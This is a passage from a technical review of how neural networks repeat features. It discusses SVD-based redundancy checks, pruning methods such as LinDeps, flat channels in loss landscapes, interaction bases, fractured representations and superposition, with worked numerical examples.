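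The local gradients don't have this limit, because the slope differs from unit to unit, and they worked better. On radar data from the ionosphere, the estimate from the gradients was two units, compared with eight from the activations. The two-unit network reached 90.0% on the test examples, and the original 28-unit network reached 86.8%. As before, the smaller network was newly trained, so the results don't show which of the original units were repeats.

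### LinDeps

LinDeps removes the units it flags without retraining, so it comes much closer to a direct test. Henry and colleagues apply it to convolutional networks one layer at a time, running a batch of 256 training images through the network and deleting the channels that pivoted QR flags at the chosen threshold τ.

The repair then requires L. In theory, L can be calculated from the QR factors, but this means inverting a matrix that may have very small diagonal entries. Henry and colleagues solve the least-squares problem instead. They multiply each convolution kernel in the next layer by the result, so that the kernel accepts fewer channels, and then repeat the procedure on that layer.

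On VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, without any other pruning method, the results were:

| τ | Parameters removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (in practice 10⁻⁶) | 24.9% | 93.68% |
| 0.05 | 34.9% | 92.65% |
| Intermediate | 40.8% | 91.08% |
| Intermediate | 43.2% | 78.60% |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 23.2% |

The first row is good evidence of linear redundancy in this network. LinDeps found the dependencies on 256 training images, and accuracy on the test images did not change. The share of channels removed was probably smaller than 24.9%, because deleting a channel removes its own kernel and part of every kernel in the next layer. Removing about 13% of the channels in each layer would have been enough to reach that figure.

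In the later rows, where τ is high, LinDeps deletes many channels that aren't repeats, so the fall to 23.2% is not evidence against the check. Because τ is relative to the largest diagonal entry of R, a channel can fall below the threshold just by being weak. For example, if two unrelated channels have columns of lengths 10 and 4, LinDeps with τ = 0.5 deletes the second, although the first contains no information about it and the repair can't restore it.

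Henry and colleagues designed LinDeps mainly to run after other pruning methods. When run after the NORTON method on VGG-16, it cut arithmetic by a further 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points of the original total with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the extra reduction was at most 0.17 points.

They suggest that ResNet-50's activations may be too noisy for linear relationships to show up, since the network classifies only about 75% of ImageNet images correctly. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, may also leave less of the network unused. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) notes that VGG-16 was designed for ImageNet and learns fewer useful filters on CIFAR-10. Doimo and colleagues also failed to find their clones on ImageNet. We can't assume that a quarter of the parameters can be removed from other networks.

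The "guaranteed performance preservation" in the paper's title holds mathematically only for the recorded activations. In the usual version of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layers have 512 channels and 2-by-2 grids, so 256 images give only 1,024 rows, many of them similar. The unchanged test accuracy is reassuring, but a dependency could still fail on unusual images.

### Are dead channels among the dependent ones?

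LinDeps deletes dead channels along with the repeated ones, because a column of zeros always falls below the threshold. Henry and colleagues don't mention dead channels, so some of the 24.9% may have come from them rather than from repeated features.

Constant channels cause a similar problem. A channel whose learned scale in batch normalization has shrunk to zero gives the same activation on every image. If ten such channels have nonzero activations, their columns are multiples of one another, and pivoted QR without centring flags at least nine of them.

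*Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training can leave many filters inactive, including in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. This happened to a large extent with the Adam optimizer and a penalty on large weights, but not at all with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and moderate regularization. Henry and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a small amount of weight decay, so inactive filters may not explain much of their result. Counting the zero and constant columns before running pivoted QR would be an easy way to check.

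Running LinDeps without the repair would also help test whether the deleted channels were repeated features. Deleting dead channels does no harm even if the next layer's weights stay the same. If accuracy stayed at 93.68%, the deleted channels were prunable, and there would be little reason to describe them as repeated features. If accuracy collapsed, the network was using them, and the remaining channels contained the same information.

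### Does the smaller network make the same predictions?

Equal accuracy is a fairly weak sign that a network's function has stayed the same, since two networks can be right equally often but make mistakes on different images. In *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, Jerry Chee, Anil Damle and colleagues therefore measured how often the original and compressed networks gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct. Their method combined pivoted QR with essentially the same repair four years before LinDeps.

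A VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, compressed to use half the arithmetic, agreed with the original network on 97.3% of test images. A network made by deleting the channels with the smallest weights and retraining had similar accuracy but agreed with the original on only 93.2%, barely more than the 93.0% for a separate VGG-16 trained from scratch.

The 97.3% figure was measured after 60 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 200 for pruning by weight size, so it doesn't show the effect of the repair alone. A version that skipped fine-tuning of the whole network but added a second compression method agreed with the original on 95.9% of images.

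Chee and colleagues also tested whether the dependencies hold on unfamiliar inputs by leaving one of the ten classes out of the pruning images. They again cut the arithmetic by half, this time without fine-tuning, and the network lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on the missing class. Pruning by weight size lost nearly all accuracy on that class, and fine-tuning on the other nine didn't restore it. The small loss under their method suggests that many of the linear relationships weren't specific to the pruning images, although the missing class also consisted of ordinary photographs. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the pruning and test data come from the same distribution.

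The amount that could be removed varied greatly. In a network that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, removing the flagged units cut 95% of the arithmetic with no significant loss of accuracy and no fine-tuning.

### Comparing units before and after the nonlinearity

In 2026, Wang proposed a different definition of redundancy, based on how the nonlinearity changes the relationships between units. The method links each unit to the units with the most similar pre-activations, then builds a second set of links from the activations. A unit gets a high score if its neighbors before the nonlinearity tend to be far from it afterwards. Wang treats units with low scores as redundant, removes a few at a time, and recalculates the scores after each round.

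A unit can have a low score without having a copy. Every unit has nearest neighbors, even if none is very near, and a unit could keep the same neighbors while computing something that no other unit does. Exact duplicates should have low scores because of each other, so every member of a group of copies might score low. It is important to recalculate the scores after each round, or the method could delete the whole group.

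Wang tested the score on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, by switching off small groups of units without retraining. Switching off high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than switching off low-scoring groups. The difference is small but statistically very clear, so the score gives some indication of which units are safer to remove.

The larger compression results are harder to interpret because each pruned network went through a final round of fine-tuning. Wang removed about half of the parameters from several small networks, and many became slightly more accurate. But most of the originals had trained for just one epoch, so the extra training alone might explain the improvement. In BERT, removing about 40% of the fully connected units and attention heads (the parts that move information between words) slightly improved the result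 on a paraphrase test, but its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.56 to 0.40, even after fine-tuning. Unless a repair replaces the fine-tuning, these experiments can't show whether the remaining units already contained what was removed.

### Does removing similar units reveal a cleaner structure?

If repeated features make a network harder to understand, removing them should make it easier to understand. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looks at this in small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's color, so you can also display any unit's activations as a picture.

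The target pictures were a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The evolved networks seem to build their pictures from sensible reusable parts. Networks trained by gradient descent can draw the same pictures, but their internal structure is usually much messier. Do and colleagues asked whether these networks had also learned some reusable parts that were hidden by redundancy.

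In each layer, the researchers paired every unit with its most similar neighbor. If the cosine similarity of the two units' activations was above a threshold, they deleted one of the two at random, then fine-tuned the network and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer shapes and more consistent left–right symmetry.

They also gave each network a compositional score. They changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it answered yes. Networks pruned to the same size by three other methods scored 0 on all three pictures. Networks pruned by similarity always scored at least 0.05, and scored higher with stronger optimizers. The score also depended heavily on depth. It peaked at a different number of layers for each picture,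 and shallower and deeper networks scored lower.

This is evidence that which units are removed matters, as well as how many. It is weaker evidence about repeated features, because the score measures how well a picture survives small changes to the weights, which is only indirectly related to having reusable parts. Do and colleagues also acknowledge that the vision-language model is an imperfect judge.

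The pruning rule can also delete units that aren't copies, because cosine similarity without centring is high whenever two units have large average activations. For example, if p and q are unrelated and vary by about 1 around zero, units that compute 10 + p and 10 + q have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

Do and colleagues didn't transfer the deleted unit's outgoing weights to its partner either, so removing even an exact copy could change the network's output until fine-tuning corrected it. They removed 94% of the weights and trained the network after every round, so it may have learned its cleaner structure during the pruning. Repeating the experiment with centred activations and the least-squares repair, and examining the units before any fine-tuning, would show whether the original network already had that structure.

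## Does a small singular value mean that a direction is unimportant?

A singular value measures how much a layer's activations vary along a direction, but the effect of that variation on the output depends on the outgoing weights and later layers. A direction can therefore be essential even if its singular value is small, or have no effect even if it is large.

### Variation and influence

Let W hold the layer's outgoing weights, with one row for each of its units and one column for each unit in the next layer. Apart from the biases, the next layer's pre-activations are HW, and the SVD splits them into one part per singular direction:

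HW = σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀW) + σ₂u₂(v₂ᵀW) + …

Each uᵢ has length 1, so the size of part i is σᵢ‖vᵢᵀW‖. A direction with σᵢ = 0 contributes nothing on the recorded inputs, whatever the weights are, but if σᵢ is small and nonzero, large weights can still make part i large. Calculating σᵢ‖vᵢᵀW‖ for every direction takes only one matrix multiplication, so it is worth doing before discarding any of them.

Both numbers are totals over the dataset, so a rare feature adds little to them, even though it may be decisive when it occurs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its root-mean-square activation (the square root of the average squared activation) is 0.01, compared with 0.71 for a unit that has an activation of 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Dividing each column by its length helps if one unit represents only the rare feature, but not if the feature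 is spread over many units.

### Two similar units that compute something new

Take two tanh units with a single input x, incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99, and outgoing weights of 50 and −50. Together they contribute

50·tanh(1.01x) − 50·tanh(0.99x)

At x = 1, the two activations differ by only 0.0084, but the pair contributes 0.42. Merging the units would erase this contribution because the outgoing weights add up to zero. The least-squares repair does better, but it still gets the shape wrong. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the results are:

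| x | Original pair | Second unit deleted, with repair | Units merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0 |

The original contribution rises and then falls, which a single tanh unit can't do.

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* derives the function that such pairs compute. Let w be the average of the two units' incoming weights, which include the biases here. Let 2ε be the distance between the two sets of weights, and Δ the direction of the difference, with length 1. If the outgoing weights are a₁ and a₂, define c = a₁ + a₂ and a = ε(a₁ − a₂). The pair's contribution is then exactly

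(c/2)·[σ((w + εΔ)·x) + σ((w − εΔ)·x)] + (a/2ε)·[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)]

Now let ε shrink while a and c stay fixed, so that the outgoing weights grow in opposite directions. The first bracket approaches 2σ(w·x). The second bracket, divided by 2ε, approaches the rate at which σ(w·x) changes as w moves in the direction Δ. The whole contribution becomes

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The first term is an ordinary unit. The second is a gated linear unit, in which σ′(w·x) controls how much of the weighted sum Δ·x gets through. In the tanh example, c is 0 and a is 1, so the limit is x(1 − tanh²x), and the pair already matches it closely at ε = 0.01.

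The ReLU version is easier to interpret, because the slope of ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For example,

100·ReLU(x₁ + 0.01x₂) − 100·ReLU(x₁)

is almost exactly x₂ when x₁ is positive and 0 when x₁ is negative. Each activation on its own is nearly ReLU(x₁), so the value of x₂ reaches the next layer only through the tiny difference between them.

If x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, the SVD gives the following, with singular values divided by √N so that they don't depend on the number of inputs:

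| Direction | Singular value / √N | Outgoing weight along it | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the units share | 1.0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| The difference between them | 0.005 | 141 | 0.71 |

The weak direction accounts for about 0.0025% of the sum of squared singular values but provides nearly all of the contribution. The looser thresholds from earlier, such as 1% of the largest singular value, would all discard it.

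### How often does training lead to such pairs?

Splitting one unit of a trained network into two copies shows where these pairs come from. The copies divide the unit's outgoing weight between them, and every division gives the same function, so the equally good settings form a line. These settings are usually saddle points, from which a small push lets training find something better. A "channel" may run parallel to such a line, and along it the training error keeps falling very slowly as the incoming weights converge and the outgoing weights grow without limit.

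*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* trained 4,420 small networks on regression tasks, starting from random weights. One target was a modified version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimization methods. The others were random functions with four levels of roughness. Most networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 units and took 2 to 16 inputs, while a few had two or three hidden layers of four units each. The nonlinearities were softplus and erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh.

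They counted a network as being in a channel if it met three conditions:

1. Its parameters had become very large, with a norm above 1,000.
2. Two units had incoming weights with a cosine similarity above 0.999.
3. More than 90% of the size of the late training updates was in the weights of those units, along the directions that make up the channel.

Training reached channels with what the paper calls "substantial probability" on every task. It did so more often when the target function was rougher, which makes sense because the slope of the nonlinearity gives the network an extra shape to fit with. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once. Some channels involved three or more units. The networks in channels had about the same training error as the others, so these solutions do not seem to be failures of training.

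In a separate experiment on networks with one to five hidden units and no biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended with exact duplicate units. Adding biases almost eliminated them, and the larger experiment, which used biases, also produced few or none. In networks like these, two units with nearly equal incoming weights are probably not copies, and merging them would be a mistake.

Diverging weights also have some theoretical support. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved in *SAD Neural Networks* that under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights of a fully connected network either converge to a point where the gradient is zero or grow without limit while the training error levels off. The proof covers networks with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, softplus and GELU. It allows for channels, but doesn't show that growing weights must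 come in pairs or how often they occur.

How common channels are in ordinary networks is less clear. The experiments used specialized solvers to follow gradient flow closely, whereas training in practice takes larger steps. Along a channel, the curvature of the error surface grows in some directions in proportion to 1/ε². Training with step size η becomes unstable once this curvature exceeds about 2/η, so the smallest gap ε it can reach is proportional to √η. Steps 100 times smaller would let the two units get only ten times closer.

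Weight decay also limits the outgoing weights, as it does for copies whose contributions nearly cancel. To make a contribution of a given size through a direction with singular value σᵢ, the network needs outgoing weights proportional to 1/σᵢ, and the penalty on them grows as 1/σᵢ². A small singular value is therefore better evidence that a direction is unimportant if the network was trained with strong weight decay. Even then, a pair that gets stuck near the start of a channel can already compute a rough version of the gated unit.

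According to the paper, channels should also occur in large models, as suggested by the groups of similar units that *Stochastic Collapse* found in convolutional networks. These groups are weak evidence for channels because their outgoing weights also matched, while outgoing weights must have opposite signs in a channel.

### How many parameters does a dependency free?

Bushnaq and colleagues count how many of a network's parameters could vary without changing its outputs on the training data. If n is a null vector of the activations, adding any multiple of n to the incoming weights of a unit in the next layer leaves that unit's pre-activation the same on every recorded input. Each unit in the next layer can have its own multiple, so one null vector frees as many parameters as the next layer has units. In the first example, units A to D have two independent null vectors. If the next layer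 has ten units, 20 of the 40 weights between the layers are free in this sense.

Dependencies among gradients are a second source of freedom. A gradient here lists how much the output would change for a small change in each of the next layer's pre-activations. Suppose the output depends on two pre-activations only through their sum. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount then has no effect on the output, so for each unit in the current layer, you can raise its weight to the first and lower its weight to the second by the same amount. Each such dependency gives at most one free parameter per unit in the current layer. The number may be lower because gradients describe only small changes, and a larger change could still affect the output.

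The third source is synchronized ReLU units, which are on for exactly the same inputs. Suppose two units have pre-activations p and q that are always positive or negative together. For any positive t,

ReLU(q + tp) = ReLU(q) + t·ReLU(p)

on those inputs. You can therefore replace the second unit's pre-activation with q + tp and cancel the change by adjusting the first unit's outgoing weights. An SVD of H can miss this completely. If p is 1, 2 and −1 on three inputs and q is 3, 1 and −2, the activations are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), which are linearly independent. The two units repeat the decision about when to switch on, but not the value they pass forward.

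For directions that are weak but not exactly null, how much the weights can change depends on how much error one allows. In the ReLU pair above, the weak direction has a root-mean-square activation of 0.005 and an outgoing weight of 141. Changing that weight by 2 changes the output by about 0.01, which may well be acceptable, but setting it to 0 removes the pair's whole contribution. So a small singular value means that the weights along a direction don't need to be precise, not that they can be zero.

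### Combining activations with gradients

Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis, a new set of directions for each layer that takes both activations and gradients into account. The calculation has two main steps:

1. Find the principal directions of the activations, drop those with zero variation, and rescale the rest so that the activations vary equally along all of them.
2. In these rescaled coordinates, collect the gradients of the network's outputs over the dataset, and find their principal directions. Drop any direction along which the gradients are always zero.

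After the first step, a direction no longer ranks highly just because the activations vary a lot along it. The second step ranks directions by how much a typical amount of variation would affect the output. For the ReLU pair, this reverses the SVD's order. The difference between the units comes first, with a score of 0.71, and the pattern they share scores almost zero. This works only if the first step keeps the weak direction, so that step's threshold should be close to rounding error.

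The basis also avoids the problem of arbitrary scales, because rescaling a ReLU unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate doesn't change the result. Two exact copies become a single direction. Like the SVD, the method can't identify which units to delete. Its derivation also assumes that activations and gradients are roughly independent, which may not be true.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that needs less computation and uses gradients of the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with ordinary principal components on two small tasks and two language models. Besides examining individual directions, they measured how many connections between directions in neighboring layers they could remove before performance suffered. If a few connections are enough, the network's computation should be easier to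 follow.

For the first task, addition modulo 113, they trained five small transformers. In the final layer, many of the principal components had no effect on the answer, while the new basis contained no such directions. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five networks were irrelevant, compared with three directions in the new basis. One would expect this advantage because the new basis takes gradients into account.

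The other results on this task were mixed. Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, so a clean direction should contain mostly one frequency. The new basis had clearly more of these directions in only one of the five networks. It needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the fully connected layer, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two.

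The results were better for five fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 60 units. The new basis needed fewer connections than the principal components did in every layer of all five networks. About 25 connections between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although there are 3,600 possible connections between the two hidden layers.

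In each layer, one direction separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. To check this interpretation, the researchers set the activations' value along this direction to the average for the correct category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention gives the network part of the answer, so the increase isn't a real improvement, but the result shows that later layers use the direction to tell the categories apart.

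The method did not make language models easier to interpret. In GPT2-small, its first four directions mostly tracked a word's position in the text, and principal components gave very similar results. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning in either basis. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections with limited loss of performance, but the new basis was only slightly and inconsistently better than principal components. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the new basis consistently needed fewer connections across the attention and fully connected layers.

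One possible reason for the difference is that the gradient step used only 500 text sequences for GPT2-small, compared with 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. But the researchers doubt that more data would help enough. They suspect the main problem is the assumption that a layer has no more features than units. If a layer of a language model has more features than units, no basis can give each feature its own direction, with or without gradients.

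These experiments didn't test whether the method finds repeated units. For finding repeated units, gradients are still a useful second check on directions that the SVD would discard, even if the resulting directions are hard to interpret.

### Dependencies that fail on new inputs

A new input can break an exact dependency and produce activations along its null vector. The outgoing weights then determine whether this affects the output.

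In their paper on free parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay should make the network ignore such activations. The part of the outgoing weights that lies along a null vector has no effect on the training error, so weight decay can shrink it to zero without increasing that error. Activity along the null vector then has no effect on the next layer, even on new inputs.

How much the unused part shrinks depends on the training. With simple gradient descent, each step multiplies the unused part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, about 2% of the unused part remains after 78,000 steps. With a tenth of that weight decay, 68% remains. The shrinking starts only once the dependency exists, which may be late in training.

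The reply also doesn't make it safe to delete a unit. Consider units A, C and D from the first example, where D = A + C on the original inputs, and suppose the next layer needs 3A + 3C. Of all the outgoing weights that provide this, the ones with the smallest sum of squares give

A + C + 2D

and they have no part along the null vector (1, 1, −1), because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Deleting D and repairing the other weights gives 3A + 3C, which matches on all the original inputs. But on the new input (1, −3), A is 1 and both C and D are 0, so the original network gives 1 and the repaired one gives 3.

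Removing the null direction from the activations while keeping all three units would have been safe. On the new input, this changes the activations from (1, 0, 0) to (⅔, −⅓, ⅓), but the next layer still gets ⅔ − ⅓ + ⅔ = 1. Weight decay therefore makes it safe to remove a null direction, but not to delete a unit. The experiment by Chee and colleagues is more direct evidence that deleting units can work on new inputs, at least when they resemble the old ones, because the loss on the missing class was small.

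To check a null vector v, you can calculate vᵀW and measure the activations along v on a varied second dataset. If vᵀW is close to zero, the direction has almost no effect on the next layer, whatever the input. If vᵀW is large and the second dataset produces activity along v, the dependency was a property of the first dataset, and the network uses the difference between the units.

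## Which repeated features does a linear check miss?

Besides mistaking weak directions for repeats, a linear check can miss real repeats, because a network can compute the same feature twice without producing a small singular value.

### Three repeats with no small singular value

Suppose one unit computes x and another computes x², and the inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. After centring, their columns are

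(−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and (2, −1, −2, −1, 2)

The columns are at right angles, so the correlation is 0 and the singular values are √14 and √10. A linear check counts two independent patterns, even though x determines x². The result depends heavily on the inputs. On 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same two units have a correlation of 0.96.

Arguably, x² doesn't repeat x. It loses the sign of x, and the next layer can't get x² from a weighted sum of x and a constant, so a separate unit for x² may be worth having.

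It is harder to defend two units that apply the same rule to different inputs. Suppose unit a has activations (1, 2, 0, 0) and unit b has (0, 0, 1, 2). For example, a might measure the size of an object on the left of an image, and b the size of an object on the right. Both singular values are √5, so the SVD treats the units as completely independent, but the network has had to learn one rule twice. Centring changes the correlation to −0.82, because each unit is off when the other is on, but the rank is still 2. (Convolutional layers avoid this kind of repeat across positions by using the same weights everywhere in the image.)

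A feature can also repeat in another layer, as with the six Llama units described earlier. If a unit in layer 1 and a unit in layer 3 both compute ReLU(x), an SVD of the two layers' activation matrices placed side by side would reveal the match. But intermediate layers often have to pass on values that later layers need, and the joined matrix doesn't show whether the network passed a value on or computed it again.

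### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) argues that ordinary training produces many repeats like a and b. It calls the result a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has separate mechanisms for something it could have computed once, and "entangled" means that it mixes things that should be independent. The paper calls the opposite a unified factored representation.

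Their evidence comes from the Picbreeder images that Do and colleagues later used. The evolved networks have irregular wiring, and gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with the evolved skull network's wiring. The researchers therefore converted that network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the color of every pixel.

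The two networks draw practically identical skulls, but pictures of their units' activations look very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns that mostly don't resemble a skull.

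The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while in the trained network it distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. Trained networks with only ReLU units were also disorganized.

They suggest that the order of learning explains the difference. Picbreeder's users found a symmetric pattern long before anyone found a skull, so everything that evolved from it inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the network to the finished picture from the start, and nothing in that process favored learning symmetry first.

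Kumar and colleagues infer that a network's outputs can be excellent while its internal representation is poor, and that this may limit how well large models generalize, create and keep learning. As possible signs of fracture in larger networks, they cite a network trained on the board game Othello that learned many rules tied to particular squares instead of one general rule. They also found that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-3 has two separate adding mechanisms, because a single mechanism that sometimes received bad inputs could also produce its errors.

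### Would the SVD notice the fracture?

Kumar and colleagues used a linear method to test whether the trained skull network was well organized in some other set of directions, not to count repeats. They displayed each layer's principal components as pictures, which looked slightly more orderly than the units but nothing like the evolved network.

Some of that improvement may be an artefact. When two units have equal variance and are correlated, their principal components are always their sum and their difference. For a and b, these are

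(1, 2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, −1, −2)

apart from centring and scale. The sum looks like a unit that applies the rule to all four inputs, even though the network learned the rule separately for each half. In the same way, a unit for the left eye and a unit for the right eye can give a perfectly symmetric principal component.

The SVD might even wrongly rank the evolved skull network as more redundant than the trained one. The layered version of the evolved network has only 24 distinct activation patterns, because many of its units pass an earlier value to the next layer. A matrix of all its layers would therefore contain many exact duplicates and have a rank of at most about 24. The trained network has many more distinct patterns.

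There are several reasons to be careful about the wider hypothesis:

- The detailed comparison covers three pictures, all of which people had selected over many generations.
- A network that has to draw only one skull gains little from learning that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the two sides, and leave this for future work.
- Asymmetric units don't show that the network learned the same rule twice. It may have learned different rules for the two sides that happen to give matching outputs.
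- The principal components are only one alternative set of directions. The researchers answer this by varying weights along random directions, which gave the same contrast, but that tests how the picture responds to changes and not whether the network repeats anything.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats fragmentation as a real limit on what deep learning systems understand. It compares fragmented understanding to a theory that is a list of unconnected claims, where evidence for one claim doesn't support the others.

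*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by contrast, describes a difference in entanglement that a linear spectrum is well suited to detecting. It considers a network that tracks several independent factors, each with a size equal to its number of states. If the network represents every combination separately, the number of dimensions is the product of the sizes. If each factor has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, the number is only the sum of the sizes, minus one for each factor. With five factors of three states each, the first case takes 243 dimensions and the second takes 10. The spectrum would not show whether the network uses one rule or several to update a factor, though, which is the question about fracture.

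### Unified factored organizers

In November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, proposed a way to get tidier representations from gradient descent. While the main network trains, a second network, the unified factored organizer or UFO, tries to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and rebuild them. The main network minimizes

task error + λ · (the UFO's reconstruction error)

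so it has to do its task with activations that are easy to compress. The method standardizes each unit's activations first, since otherwise the main network could reduce the reconstruction error just by making them smaller.

One version compresses each column of the activation matrix, which holds one unit's activations over all inputs. The other compresses each row, which holds a whole layer's activations on one input. For the butterfly, the column version compressed each unit's 65,536 pixel values into two numbers. The UFO learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, it might adapt to the irregular ones and stop pushing the main network to change them.

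On the butterfly, both versions could produce visibly more symmetric units than ordinary training, but results varied with the random starting weights. The featured networks also drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately, and quality was judged by eye.

The other experiment gives numbers. It measured how long a small transformer takes to grok division modulo 97, meaning that it starts solving unseen problems long after it has memorized the training ones. All of these runs used weight decay:

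| Added to weight decay | Median steps to grok | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO on activations, columns | 48,000 | 7 of 8 |
| UFO on activations, rows | 31,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Random, untrained UFO on activations, rows | 41,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO on attention weights, columns | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO on attention weights, rows | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |

Without weight decay, the column version on attention weights cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never grokked. The column version on activations succeeded in only one of eight runs. The step counts don't include training the UFO.

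These effects are large, but they are only indirect evidence about fracture. The biggest gains came from attention weights, which aren't in the activation matrix. For the row version on activations, an untrained UFO provided most of the benefit, so much of the speedup may come simply from pushing activations towards fewer dimensions.

The UFO is a nonlinear network and doesn't use a linear spectrum. Sheppard and colleagues describe a related method by Kazanskii that comes closer to using one, because it penalizes variance outside a layer's top principal components. Kazanskii's method also speeds up grokking, by about a factor of two in transformers.

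They also note that the column version's butterfly network has "many redundant and regular hidden nodes". An SVD would probably find more repeats in it than in the disorganized baseline. If Sheppard and colleagues are right about which representation is better, a less fractured network can have many linearly redundant units, so we shouldn't use the number of these units to measure how well organized a network is.

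### Singular vectors are not features

It is tempting to treat each singular direction as one feature. This usually fails, partly because singular directions have to be at right angles and features don't. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two units, and each is active on half of the inputs, never together. The singular directions are

(0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89)

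which are the features' sum and difference, scaled to length 1. Neither is a feature. If the features did happen to be at right angles and equally strong, the singular values would be equal, and the SVD could return any pair of perpendicular directions, as with the null vectors earlier. In recorded data the values are rarely exactly equal, so small accidents of the sample decide which pair comes out.

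A layer may also have more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units, whose activations can be negative, carry three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one feature is active at a time, the next layer can recover all three perfectly. A ReLU unit with incoming weights f₁ receives 1 when f₁ is active and −0.5 when either of the others is active, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. When f₁ and f₂ are both active, the units for f₁ and f₂ each receive 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. The SVD gives two equal singular values for this layer, although it has three features.

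Researchers now dispute how often this happens in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing units in InceptionV1, an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

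Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that units in a language model contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, but not in the units of its fully connected layers. If that is right, superposition is a smaller problem for an SVD of the matrices discussed here than for an SVD of the residual stream.

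The SVD can miss repeats even in a layer of perfectly clear units. Cammarata reports that a unit for cars in general splits into units for specific kinds of car when the network has more capacity. These units respond to different photographs, so their columns are probably close to independent, but they may all repeat much of the work of recognizing a car.

### Features that need more than one dimension

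Some features don't fit on a single direction. For example, a network can represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, with day k at the angle θ = 2πk/7 and two units that compute cos θ and sin θ. The cosine unit alone doesn't identify the day. If Monday is day 0, cos θ is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The SVD gives two singular values of √3.5, so it counts two patterns for what most people would call one feature.

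Two more units could compute cos 2θ and sin 2θ. They place the same seven days on the same circle in a different order, so either pair of units is enough to identify the day. But all four columns are at right angles to each other, so the SVD yields four equally strong patterns. The modular addition networks mentioned earlier combine several frequencies similarly. The extra frequencies may still be useful, because days that are close at one frequency can be far apart at another.

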